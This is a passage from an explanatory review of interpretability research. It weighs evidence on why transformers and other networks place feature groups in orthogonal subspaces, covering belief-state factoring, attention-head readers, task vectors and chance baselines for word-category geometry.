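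Shai and colleagues tried replacing between 0.1% and 50% of tokens with random ones. At every rate, the activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At rates up to 5%, they stayed close to the factored form. At 10% and above, they later spread over more dimensions, which allowed better predictions. Even at 50%, the final spread of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

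The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning a tendency that comes from the network and its training method rather than from the data. The timing may have a simpler explanation. The separate beliefs account for most of what an observer can predict, and the correlations add only a small correction, as in the example above. The network may therefore learn the separate beliefs first because they reduce the loss most. Under either explanation, a network whose training stops early, or whose data contain only weak correlations, would end up with a factored representation that isn't quite accurate.

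### Networks without attention heads

Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with the five independent processes on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which have no attention heads and carry a single state vector forward as they read one token at a time. They also tested LSTMs, a type of RNN with gates that control what the state keeps.

| Network | Width | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
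|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 120 | 11 |
| Simple RNN | 32 | about 10 |
| Simple RNN | 64 | about 16 |
| Factored prediction | | 10 |
| Joint prediction | | about 135 |

The wider RNN used more dimensions than the factored form needs, and an LSTM with a width of 32 behaved similarly. A simple RNN with a width of 256 was wide enough for the joint representation, but its activations were still closer to the factored one. In every network, linear maps recovered the beliefs about all five processes.

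Factoring therefore doesn't require attention heads, although it was less sharp without them. Dimension counts and linear readout tests don't establish that the RNNs' subspaces were orthogonal. Evidence about angles in a model without attention heads has to come from other work.

### Why gradient descent might produce right angles

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied a much simpler model of next-token prediction, in which the world consists of two-valued concepts, such as gender (male or female). The context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open, while the next token determines them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves gender open, and "king" or "queen" determines it.

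The model is a pair of lookup tables, with a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(f · g), as in the output layer of a transformer. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

f · (g_queen − g_king)

Take two contexts that differ only in whether they also reveal that the text is in English. Knowing the language doesn't change the odds between these two English words. If the model has learned the right probabilities, its log-odds must be the same in both contexts. Subtracting one from the other gives

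(f_language known − f_language unknown) · (g_queen − g_king) = 0

The vector that adds information about the language is orthogonal to the vector that distinguishes "queen" from "king". Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this for concepts that are unrelated in the data.

One of these vectors belongs to the contexts and the other to the output, so the equation doesn't yet show that gender and language have orthogonal directions within the same space. That follows if each concept's context and output vectors point in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, tends to align the two. If a context rules out "female", the model should give "queen" a probability of zero, which it can only approach by making a dot product larger and larger. For a simplified part of the training problem, the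 researchers prove that gradient descent does this by turning a concept's context and output vectors towards the same direction.

A related result in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) supports the assumption that training gets the odds right. When the context vectors are held fixed and the output weights are trained, gradient descent matches the scores of possible next tokens to their true log-odds within the subspace that the data determine.

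Jiang and colleagues also simulated their model with three to seven concepts and one dimension per concept. The context and output directions for the same concept had an average cosine between 0.97 and 0.99. Different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically dependent, a case the theorem doesn't cover. They suggest that vectors for the same concept grow long because their dot product has to be large. Dot products between different concepts often have to stay small, and a small dot product between long vectors means a cosine close to zero.

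In the language model LLaMA-2, output directions for different concepts were also nearly orthogonal. But the context and output directions for the same concept aligned much less closely than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions can fail in real language models, for example when a word has two meanings and so doesn't determine every concept.

The simulations show nearly orthogonal directions forming in a model with no attention heads. This is stronger evidence against the literal reader view than the RNN results, which don't measure angles. It also fits the default view's claim that generic training pressure can be enough. But the derivation depends on the output vectors, which are what read the concepts.

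### How the starting weights matter

The size of a network's initial random weights affects what kind of representation it learns. In lazy learning, which occurs with large initial weights, the hidden layers change little and training mostly adjusts the final readout. In rich learning, which occurs with small initial weights, the hidden layers reorganize to suit the task.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared the two regimes in a network with one hidden layer. The network received an image of a blurred spot and an extra input indicating the task. One task was to classify the spot by its horizontal position, and the other was to classify it by its vertical position.

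Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but their hidden layer kept both positions in both tasks, in a grid much like the input's. Rich networks shrank the irrelevant position in each task, leaving two flattened sets of activations at right angles. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in rich networks, compared with nine in lazy networks, and the rich networks' predictions were more robust to noise.

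The rich networks did this by switching units on and off. The inputs for the two tasks had opposite effects on many hidden units, so the ReLU silenced each of these units in one task and let it respond in the other. Up to about 60% of the units responded in only one task. The same geometry appeared when Flesch and colleagues started with large weights but penalized them during training.

The horizontal and vertical positions were already at right angles in the input, and both kinds of network kept them that way. The main effect of rich learning was to remove information that the current task didn't need. This fits poorly with the strongest form of the default view. If orthogonal subspaces formed regardless of use, one might expect the irrelevant position to get its own subspace, but the network largely discarded it.

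*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its rich networks discarded irrelevant inputs, while its lazy networks kept random, nearly orthogonal projections of the inputs. Near-orthogonality can therefore be left over from the initial weights. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) also found that the initial weights affect the result, with larger ones moving networks from shared to independent representations.

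The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained look like cases of rich learning, since their activations shrank from about 100 dimensions to 11 and their embeddings changed completely. The researchers varied the number of layers and heads, the width and the sequence length, but it remains open whether a transformer with much larger initial weights would predict as well while leaving the subspaces overlapping. Testing this would require measuring the subspaces directly. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) cautions that conventional measures of rich and lazy learning, such as how far the weights move, can overlook differences in what a network represents.

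### The output matrix reads every factor

When the five processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five symbols. The transformer has to forecast every process to score a token, so its output matrix has to read all five factors at every position. In this experiment, the forecasts also depend on every part of each belief, because different beliefs about a process always give different forecasts for its next symbol.

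Shai and colleagues measured the overlaps after the last layer, where no attention heads remain to read the factors. However, heads in earlier layers could have used the factors, and the residual stream could have carried the arrangement forward. The RNNs and Jiang and colleagues' lookup tables weaken this explanation because they have no attention heads, but they don't weaken the broader claim that something must read the features for orthogonal subspaces to arise.

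This experiment also could not have tested the broader claim, because a belief state by definition contains only information relevant to future tokens. If a sixth process had emitted symbols that carried no information about later symbols, the theory would not predict a subspace for tracking it.

Some evidence suggests that the output layer influences how a network stores information. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on modular division, replacing its output matrix with an MLP, which can read information that isn't laid out along fixed directions. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but the accuracy of a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the network still learned a linear layout, so the MLP allowed other layouts but didn't require them. The experiment did not test whether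 features were orthogonal.

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, report what looks like a counterexample to orthogonality by default. They trained mice on two virtual tracks that looked identical in places, and trained artificial networks to predict what a mouse would see next. In the mice, activity at the identical-looking places became nearly orthogonal between the two tracks. Transformers, LSTMs and some simple RNNs predicted accurately, but their activity at those places stayed highly correlated. RNNs with a softmax inside the network developed orthogonal activity.

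Sun and colleagues explain that accurate prediction requires orthogonal activity only in the subspace that the output reads. Activity in the other dimensions doesn't affect performance, so it can stay correlated. This supports the broader reader view. But they compared whole activity vectors, and factored representations could produce the same correlations. If a network stored the place in one subspace and the track in an orthogonal one, its vectors for the same place on both tracks would still be correlated because they would share the place component.

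### How belief states differ from feature groups

A Mess3 process is in only one of its three hidden states at a time, but an observer's belief state can give all three positive probability. After one 0, for example, it is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A feature group would allow only the corners of the triangle of probability distributions over the hidden states, while belief states also use its interior. A belief state is at a corner only when the observer is certain of the hidden state. A language model can be certain about the previous token but often can't be about the topic. Bloch Walk doesn't even have a finite set of mutually exclusive hidden states.

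Directions within a subspace also overlap for different reasons. In Huang and Hahn's autoencoder, mutually exclusive features overlapped because space was limited, and some became orthogonal when it had more room. Shai and colleagues argue that the overlap in a belief triangle, where nearby points represent similar predictions, is useful in itself and would not disappear with more dimensions. Their main transformer had 120 dimensions for a representation that needs about ten, so a shortage of space can't explain why the factors are in separate subspaces.

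The symbols in the token embedding form exclusive groups, but the groups are small. Seventeen features share 12 dimensions, so they are far less crowded than the current and previous tokens in GPT-2 Small.

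## The case that a reading attention head creates the subspace

In the experiments described so far, orthogonal subspaces formed either without any attention heads or with an output layer that read every feature. A defender of the reader view has to explain how overlap between feature groups harms an attention head, and show that adding a head changes the angles between their subspaces.

### Four terms in one attention score

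Take the induction head again. At the second "Ada", it searches for a position whose previous token is "Ada". Let c and p be the vectors for the current and previous token at the attending position, and c′ and p′ the same vectors at a candidate position. If we ignore everything else in the residual stream, then r = c + p and s = c′ + p′, and the attention score has four terms:

rᵀ W_QK s = cᵀ W_QK p′ + cᵀ W_QK c′ + pᵀ W_QK p′ + pᵀ W_QK c′

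Only the term cᵀ W_QK p′ compares the current token at the attending position with the previous token at the candidate position, which is the match the head needs. The other three terms compare current with current, previous with previous, and previous with current.

Softmax removes part of this. Adding the same number to every candidate's score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. So a term affects attention only to the extent that it differs between candidates. If all candidates had the same current token, the two terms containing c′ would be constant and drop out. The contribution of any component shared by all the current-token vectors also drops out. But candidates in real text have different current and previous tokens, so in general none of the four terms cancels completely, and the three unwanted ones disturb the match.

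A vocabulary of two tokens, "Ada" and "Bob", shows how large the disturbance can be. The current tokens are represented by (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the previous tokens by opposite points on another line. The head reads the attending position along the current-token line and each candidate along the previous-token line, and its score is three times the product of the two readings. If the lines are orthogonal, the score depends only on the intended match, between the attending position's current token and the candidate's previous token. If the previous-token line tilts to (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, the score also compares the two positions' current tokens and their previous tokens, each with 0.6 times the weight of the intended match. It also compares the attending position's previous token with the candidate's current token, with 0.36 times that weight.

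The attending position holds "Ada", and there is one candidate of each kind:

| Candidate | Share of attention, orthogonal | Tilted, attending "Ada" follows "Bob" | Tilted, attending "Ada" follows "Ada" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada" after "Ada" | 49.9% | 74.1% | 99.7% |
| "Bob" after "Ada" | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.3% |
| "Ada" after "Bob" | 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| "Bob" after "Bob" | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

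The head should divide its attention equally between the two positions that follow "Ada". With tilted groups, it attends much more to the position where the current token is also "Ada". The size of this difference depends on the word before the attending "Ada", even though that word is irrelevant to the match.

A head could avoid this by reading along different directions, without moving the features. The expansion therefore shows why training with a head might favour separate groups, but not why those groups would be exactly orthogonal.

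The same head also copies the current token from the position it attends to, so at that position it needs one group for matching and the other for copying. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues consider induction in which matching and copying use mostly disjoint subspaces. They assume this separation, rather than report it as a finding, to work out how a penalty on complicated heads would behave. They see explaining why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

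### Adding a head to the autoencoder

Franco and colleagues tested how an attention head affects features by adding a head to the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. The autoencoder still compresses and reconstructs its inputs. The head compares one compressed vector with several others and divides its attention among them. In the simplest case, the target attention score for each candidate is the strength of feature 0 in the attending vector multiplied by the strength of feature 1 in the candidate, and all other features should have no effect.

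The network minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = reconstruction loss + λ × attention loss

The reconstruction loss is the autoencoder's original loss. The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the head's attention and the target attention. The constant λ sets the balance between the two losses. Training can adjust both the QK matrix and the feature directions.

| Features | Dimensions | Features the head should read | Arrangement after training |
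|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | no head | ten pairs pointing in opposite directions, one pair per dimension |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | both orthogonal to the other 18 |
| 100 | 50 | 40, in 20 pairs | all 40 orthogonal to the other 60 |

This comparison is the best evidence for the reader view. All 20 features have the same statistics and count equally in the reconstruction loss, so only the head's target distinguishes features 0 and 1 from the rest. The default view can explain why orthogonal subspaces form in this network, but it can't predict that these two features will be the ones that share a line with no other feature.

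Even without the head, however, the space divides into orthogonal one-dimensional subspaces, because the ten pairs that form lie on ten lines at right angles to one another. The features are statistically alike, so this pairing doesn't correspond to any function, whereas with the head, the division matches what a later component uses.

The isolated features leave fewer dimensions for the others. Shi and colleagues' lower bound implies that the squared overlaps among 20 unit vectors in ten dimensions add up to at least 20, and the ten opposite pairs reach exactly this minimum. Once two features have dimensions to themselves, the other 18 share eight dimensions, and their minimum is 22.5. The effect could be much stronger in the larger network. If the 40 features are also orthogonal to one another, the remaining 60 have only ten dimensions left, and the minimum rises from 100 to 300. A head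 that gives the features it reads their own dimensions can therefore increase the overlap among the features it doesn't read.

### Which loss makes the angle right

Franco and colleagues think that the features become orthogonal because this reduces the reconstruction loss, and that the head determines which features are affected. The form of the two losses supports this explanation, although the attention loss probably contributes more than they suggest.

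Suppose feature 5 points opposite to feature 0, as it might without a head. When only feature 5 is on, the readout of feature 0 is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The attention score has no ReLU, so if feature 5 is on in the attending vector and feature 1 is on in a candidate, the score is negative when it should be zero. No QK matrix can fix this, because features 0 and 5 lie on the same line and any matrix that responds to one responds to the other. The attention loss therefore creates pressure to move feature 5 off that line.

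But the attention loss doesn't require orthogonality. If all the other features lie in a subspace that doesn't contain feature 0, a suitable QK matrix can read feature 0 exactly, even if feature 0 isn't orthogonal to them. The reconstruction is less flexible because it uses the same matrix W to write and to read. It reads each feature along that feature's own direction, so any overlap between features, positive or negative, affects the readouts. On this account, the head causes the features it reads to get a separate subspace, and the reconstruction loss then makes that subspace orthogonal to the other features.

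One way to test this is to train the features with the attention loss alone. Franco and colleagues left out the reconstruction loss in an experiment on a different question, but they kept the features fixed.

A language model has no reconstruction loss, so the toy result carries over only if next-token training similarly pushes the model to keep features readable along their own directions. Other components that read the features could have this effect, but the experiment doesn't show that a single attention head would be enough.

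### What the theorems prove

The proofs use a standard way of taking a matrix apart, the singular value decomposition. It writes the QK matrix as a sum of simple pieces, so that the attention score becomes

rᵀ W_QK s = Σ_k σ_k (r · u_k)(v_k · s)

The matrix's singular vectors are the u_k, which are orthogonal to one another, and the v_k, which are also orthogonal to one another. The numbers σ_k are its singular values. Each term multiplies the attending vector's component along u_k by the candidate's component along v_k. In the experiment with one pair of interest, the trained head had a single large singular value, and the corresponding u lined up with feature 0 and the corresponding v with feature 1.

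Theorem 1 concerns a head that learns while the features stay fixed. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in the attending vector, and the columns of Y those that can occur in a candidate. If the head should respond to the pair x₁ and y₁, the attention loss has a unique minimum at

W_QK = α (XXᵀ)⁻¹ x₁ y₁ᵀ (YYᵀ)⁻¹

where α is a constant. This matrix has one nonzero singular value. When the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ only rescale vectors, so the head reads exactly along x₁ and y₁. When the features are uneven, the inverse matrices turn the reading directions away from crowded parts of the space.

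Like the four-term expansion, the proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every candidate's score leaves the softmax output unchanged. The head matches the target attention perfectly only if its scores equal the target scores up to such a constant. Subtracting one candidate's score from the others removes the constant. Because the features vary independently, only one matrix then fits every input.

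However, the target scores in the theorem come from a "teacher" matrix, which the researchers define by the formula above. The theorem therefore proves that training recovers the teacher, but not that every way of specifying the desired attention leads to this matrix. The formula is still a sensible choice. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no matrix responds to one pair and ignores all others, and the teacher is the least-squares approximation to such a matrix. Theorem 1 describes how a head adapts to its features and does not address the angles between them.

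For the angles, Franco and colleagues turn the set-up around in Theorem 3. They fix the QK matrix and let features move. The head now reads two pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and its strongest singular vectors already match x₁ and y₁. Training chooses x₂ and y₂ to minimize

attention loss + (μ/2)(y₁ · y₂)²

where μ sets the strength of a penalty on overlap. If some arrangement with y₁ and y₂ at right angles reaches the lowest possible attention loss, every optimal solution has y₁ · y₂ = 0. If orthogonality costs at least an extra attention loss of Δ, the overlap |y₁ · y₂| can be at most √(2Δ/μ).

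This proof depends mostly on the penalty, which is a poor substitute for the real reconstruction loss. The penalty is largest when two features point in opposite directions, yet without a head the autoencoder arranges all its features in opposite pairs. The theorem also covers only features that the head reads. There is still no proof of the main experimental result, that these features become orthogonal to the ones the head doesn't read.

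### The head moves before the features

In another run, the head had to read four pairs of features, with target scores that declined from one pair to the next. The network again had 20 features and ten dimensions. Franco and colleagues tracked its features and singular vectors over 10,000 training steps.

Feature 0, from the most important pair, barely changed direction. The head's first singular vector moved until it lined up with feature 0 at about step 1,500. The next singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000. Feature 1, from the next pair, changed direction only after that, and did so abruptly. The same pattern repeated for the remaining pairs.

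The researchers suggest that singular vectors move to reduce the attention loss, while features move to reduce the reconstruction loss. Because the head can follow a moving feature, the features can become orthogonal without making the attention worse.

For the second pair, this order of events is what we would expect if the head caused the rearrangement. But it comes from a single run, and order alone doesn't establish cause. The comparison between networks with and without a head is more informative.

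Franco and colleagues also varied λ over two orders of magnitude, along with the number of features, the size of the head, the number of candidates and the random starting weights. Features of interest still aligned with singular vectors, except when each feature was on in less than about 4% of inputs, so the pairs the head was supposed to detect rarely appeared. Alignment implies that the features a head reads at the attending position are nearly orthogonal to one another, because singular vectors are orthogonal. It doesn't imply that they are orthogonal to features the head doesn't read, so these checks don't cover the main result.

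### From single features to whole groups

The features in this toy model don't form groups, since any two of them can occur together. An induction head in GPT-2 Small has to match about 50,000 possible tokens through 64 dimensions, so it can't give each token its own singular vector.

In a smaller experiment with the toy model, Franco and colleagues limited the head to five dimensions and gave it between five and ten pairs to read. When the pairs outnumbered the dimensions, the most important pairs each had their own singular vector, while the least important ones all shared the vector with the smallest singular value. The head could no longer distinguish the pairs that shared a vector, and could respond to a feature from one pair together with a feature from another.

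An induction head that treated tokens this way would match common words accurately and confuse the rest. Mutual exclusiveness could prevent this, since a head that has to recognize only one token at a time can work despite some overlap between tokens. By the logic of the four-term expansion, the head would then work better if the whole previous-token group were kept apart from the current-token group, with overlap allowed within each group. This is a plausible extension of the toy result, but the experiment has no groups to test it on.

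### Traces in Pythia and GPT-2

In a trained language model, nobody knows the true feature directions, so researchers can't check directly whether those directions line up with a head's singular vectors. But they can easily compute the terms σ_k (r · u_k)(v_k · s). If a head attends to a position because of one or a few features, and those features align with singular vectors, a few terms should account for most of the score. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition.

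They applied the idea to relative attention, which is the score of the attended position minus the average score of the other candidates. The subtraction removes anything that is equal for all candidates, as softmax does.

Their main test used 130 training checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The prompt introduces Simon and Andrew at work in a restaurant, then says that Simon gives a basketball to someone, but stops just before that person's name. The trained model continues with "Andrew". Earlier research had identified 12 heads that contribute to this answer. Three of them are induction heads, which attend from the second "Simon" to the "and" that followed the first one, so they perform the match in the running example.

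Early in training, many terms contributed to these heads' relative attention. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reproduce it. The change was strong in some heads and weak in others.

This sparsity depends on which directions the head reads, not just on how strongly it reads them. In a control experiment that randomly rotated the QK matrix's singular vectors but kept its singular values, the decomposition did not become sparse during training. The largest contributions also often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. Both results suggest that a few very large singular values in the QK matrix don't explain the sparsity.

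The results were similar in the finished GPT-2 model, using 128 prompts of the same type with different names, objects and wording. Most of the heads needed only a few terms.

GPT-2's features are much less evenly spread than the theory assumes. Franco and colleagues' theorem on approximate alignment requires a score below 0.5 on a scale where perfectly even features score zero. They estimated that GPT-2's layers score between 10 and 55, using a dictionary of features that an earlier project had extracted from the model's activations. In a toy model with unevenness close to GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75. But the researchers had placed the features of interest in an orthogonal subspace before distorting the space, so the test shows that a head can find such features but doesn't show that it creates them.

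The results for Pythia and GPT-2 support the claim that a head reads a few directions for a given match, but they don't measure the angles between those directions and the features the head ignores. A head could learn to read along a few singular vectors even if other features had components along them, as long as the interference was small on the prompts tested. The evidence from real models is therefore consistent with the reader view but doesn't test its central claim about orthogonal subspaces.

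### Two ways of inferring a task

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* studies something closer to feature groups, because each training sequence belongs to exactly one task. In one experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of a biased six-sided die. Three major dice produce 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor dice produce the rest.

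If the die is one of the three major ones, the best strategy is to work out which. If the die is unfamiliar, a good predictor counts the rolls. After t rolls, of which n_a showed face a, it gives that face a probability of

(n_a + 1) / (t + 6)

Other experiments used Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it, and linear regression problems.

For each of the three major tasks, the researchers computed a task vector by subtracting the overall average activation from the average activation on that task. The three vectors span a plane. On major tasks, activations in the middle layers lay close to this plane. Each was close to a mixture of the three vectors, with weights that tracked the probability of each task. This resembles the belief triangles that Shai and colleagues found.

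On unfamiliar tasks, the activations also lay largely in the task plane early in training. Much of the activation stayed there when there were few minor tasks, but with many, the activations became nearly orthogonal to the plane as the network learned to predict unfamiliar sequences from counts. All the networks had the same number of dimensions, so the size of the space doesn't explain the difference.

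The researchers measured the angle more carefully in a network with a 128-dimensional residual stream, trained on Markov chains. They searched the whole residual stream for the two directions that mattered most for predictions on unfamiliar tasks. In a middle layer, the overlap between these directions and the task subspace was between 0.08 and 0.14 during the first 3,000 training steps, then fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 as the second mode developed. Random subspaces of the same size have an average overlap of about 0.016, so the final value alone would prove little. The fall is evidence of learning because the overlap started at five to nine times that level.

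A different measurement helps separate use from mere presence. The researchers also located the subspace from which a linear probe could best decode the statistics of unfamiliar sequences:

| Layer | Overlap of task subspace with directions that matter for prediction | Overlap of task subspace with directions that a probe uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.849 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
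| 3 | 0.014 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

In layers 2 and 3, the directions from which a probe could decode the statistics lay almost inside the task subspace, but the directions that affected predictions were nearly orthogonal to it. The researchers explain the first result by saying that the network also records which major tasks an unfamiliar one resembles. Orthogonality in these layers therefore depended on how the network used the information, as expected under the reader view. In layers 4 and 5, both sets of directions overlapped little with the task subspace.

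To test whether the network used the two subspaces for different purposes, the researchers suppressed each in turn by subtracting between 1.5 and 2.5 times the activation's component in that subspace. The table gives the resulting damage in the middle layers as a percentage of the improvement the network normally gets from context, so 100% means the whole improvement is gone.

| Experiment | Task subspace suppressed: damage on major tasks | Task subspace suppressed: damage on unfamiliar tasks | Orthogonal directions suppressed: damage on major tasks | Orthogonal directions suppressed: damage on unfamiliar tasks |
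|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions instead lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks by at most 3%. Later layers therefore read the two subspaces for different purposes. The evidence for the angle between the subspaces comes from the unrestricted search, because in this test the researchers deliberately chose the orthogonal directions from outside the task subspace.

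The results from pretrained language models are weaker. In 11 of 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, activations on unfamiliar word tasks were nearly orthogonal to the subspace for familiar ones, but so were activations on ordinary prose with no task. Without tests that suppress the subspaces in these models, near-orthogonality may only mean that the familiar tasks are absent. In the remaining model, Gemma-3-4B, activations on both unfamiliar tasks and ordinary prose overlapped substantially with the subspace for familiar tasks.

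The mode for unfamiliar tasks also poses a problem for the default view's usual explanation, which is that features need orthogonal directions because they occur together. No sequence comes from both a major task and an unfamiliar one, so by that reasoning information about the two could share directions. The objection isn't decisive, because at the start of a sequence a network doesn't have enough information to distinguish the two kinds, and may have to represent both possibilities.

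The paper's explanation combines both views. It starts with packing results, in which orthogonal directions minimize interference when there is enough room. This is the kind of generic pressure the default view relies on. It then adds the tentative argument, described earlier, that later layers need the task subspace to be free of other information. The researchers prove that the representation of unfamiliar tasks must leave the task subspace when it needs many more dimensions than that subspace has, but the proof doesn't determine the angle.

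Even if the argument about later layers is right, the reader doesn't have to be an attention head. To show that the task subspace contains enough information for good predictions, the researchers constructed two extra transformer layers that turn it into next-token probabilities. They set the attention output to zero in both layers, so only the MLPs read the subspace.

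## The sceptical case from high dimensions

A sceptic can argue that much of the orthogonality needs no explanation from training, though the default view and the reader view both assume it does. Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, and both the architecture and the researchers' measurements can add to the effect. To judge this argument, we need to know how much overlap chance alone would produce.

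### What chance predicts

If we rotate the space so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first entry of the second vector. That entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

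Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, has 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022. Two such directions are typically about one degree from a right angle.

The same reasoning works for subspaces. Suppose the first k axes span one k-dimensional subspace. The squared length of a random unit vector's projection onto it is the sum of k squared entries, which averages k/d. If we measure overlap as the average squared cosine, two random k-dimensional subspaces therefore have an expected overlap of k/d. A head in GPT-2 Small can write to 64 of the model's 768 dimensions, and the expected overlap between two random subspaces of that size is 64/768, or 0.083.

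The value varies little between random pairs, with a standard deviation of only about 0.002. A measured overlap of 0.07 would therefore be clearly below chance, whereas 0.083 would be no evidence of learning. Two random subspaces of this size also typically contain a pair of directions, one in each, that are only about 56 degrees apart, which is much closer than the average overlap suggests. Random subspaces are thus further from orthogonal than random single directions, which are nearly orthogonal.

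### Categories in Gemma's output matrix

The sharpest dispute about chance concerns word categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma's output matrix, which has one vector for each of 256,000 tokens. They looked for a vector for "animal" that would make animal words more likely when added to the residual stream, without changing the odds between mammals and birds. If such vectors exist for "animal" and "mammal", they proved, then

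animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals is orthogonal to the animal direction. The paper also represents a set of categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape, with a category at each corner.

They tested this on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated a vector close to the average of its words' vectors. Across the hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero.

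*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same geometry in cases where it should not appear. The paper applies Park and colleagues' code to made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also looked orthogonal and formed polytopes, as did animal categories in an untrained, random output matrix. Words for joy were centred near zero along the sadness direction, although the critics expected them to be negative. That expectation is debatable, since words for joy and sadness can appear in similar contexts.

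The critics are clearly right about polytopes. Any three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and a random vector in 2,048 dimensions almost never falls inside a shape spanned by a few others. A polytope is therefore no evidence of what the model learned. The orthogonality claim is harder to settle, because at least two things could produce orthogonality without training.

### Whitening

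Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues changed the coordinates. If γ(y) is the output vector of token y, they used

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This operation, called whitening, subtracts the average token vector and then stretches and squeezes the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. The critics argue that it causes much of the orthogonality.

In the two-dimensional toy language with tilted articles, whitening makes non-orthogonal subspaces orthogonal. "Cat" is (1, 0), "the" is (0.6, 0.8), "dog" and "a" are their respective opposites, and the two groups overlap by 0.36. If all four texts are equally common, the variance of their vectors is four times as large in one direction as in the other. Whitening equalises the variance, which puts the animals and articles at exact right angles. It would do the same for any tilt that didn't put both groups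 on the same line.

Whitening the output matrix gives the token vectors a variance of 1 along every direction and an average squared length of 2,048. The typical cosine between a token vector and any fixed direction is therefore about 1/√2048, whether or not the matrix was trained. But this is an average over the whole vocabulary, and most tokens have nothing to do with animals, so the animal words can still share a direction.

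The critics illustrate their argument with a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions, and assume that whitening makes all the token vectors orthogonal. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and *a* alone a "lant", and claim that Park and colleagues' equation holds for these meaningless categories. The equation requires blegg · (lant − blegg) to be zero, but they define blegg as the sum a + b + c, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. If blegg is instead the average of the three vectors, blegg · lant and blegg · blegg are both 1/3 and the equation holds, but the example then depends on how the category vectors are estimated.

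### Nested word lists

Every mammal word is also an animal word, so the parent category's word list contains the child's. Park and colleagues show in an appendix that this overlap alone can produce their result. Suppose all word vectors are orthogonal, with squared length L², and the parent category has N words. The dot product of the parent's average vector with the child's average is L²/N, and so is its dot product with itself. The parent's average is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two averages, whatever the words mean.

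Without nesting, high dimensionality would not make the parent vector orthogonal to child-minus-parent. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the parent and child-minus-parent would be −0.71, because subtracting the parent adds a component in the opposite direction. The critics' phrase "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" therefore leaves out nesting, which is also needed to explain the result.

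The 2025 published version of Park and colleagues' paper doesn't cite the critique, but it includes controls for the same objection. In one, they shuffled the output matrix, giving each word another word's vector. In another, they broke the nesting by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words.

| Output matrix | Words used | Cosine between parent and child-minus-parent |
|---|---|---|
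| Trained | all | near 0 |
| Shuffled | all | near 0 |
| Trained | separate 70% samples | near 0 |
| Shuffled | separate 70% samples | about −0.2 |
| Trained, with a random category as parent | all or 70% samples | far from 0 |

The first two rows support the critics, since the result still appears when the vectors are unrelated to the words. The next two rows support Park and colleagues. For unrelated word vectors, the 70% samples should give a cosine of about −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent, which fits the shuffled result. The cosine for the trained matrix stays near zero, probably because real mammal words share a direction, so different samples of them have similar averages.

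Another test supports this reading. Park and colleagues estimated each category vector from 70% of the category's words, then measured how far the remaining words extended along it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored close to 1 in the trained matrix and close to 0 in the shuffled one, so training had clearly organized the words by meaning.

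The critics' results with made-up categories don't rebut these controls, because their word lists are nested too. A reader commenting on the post asked why anyone would expect the plot for a random category to look different when its words also help define the parent direction. The same objection applies to the original plot of mammals and animals.

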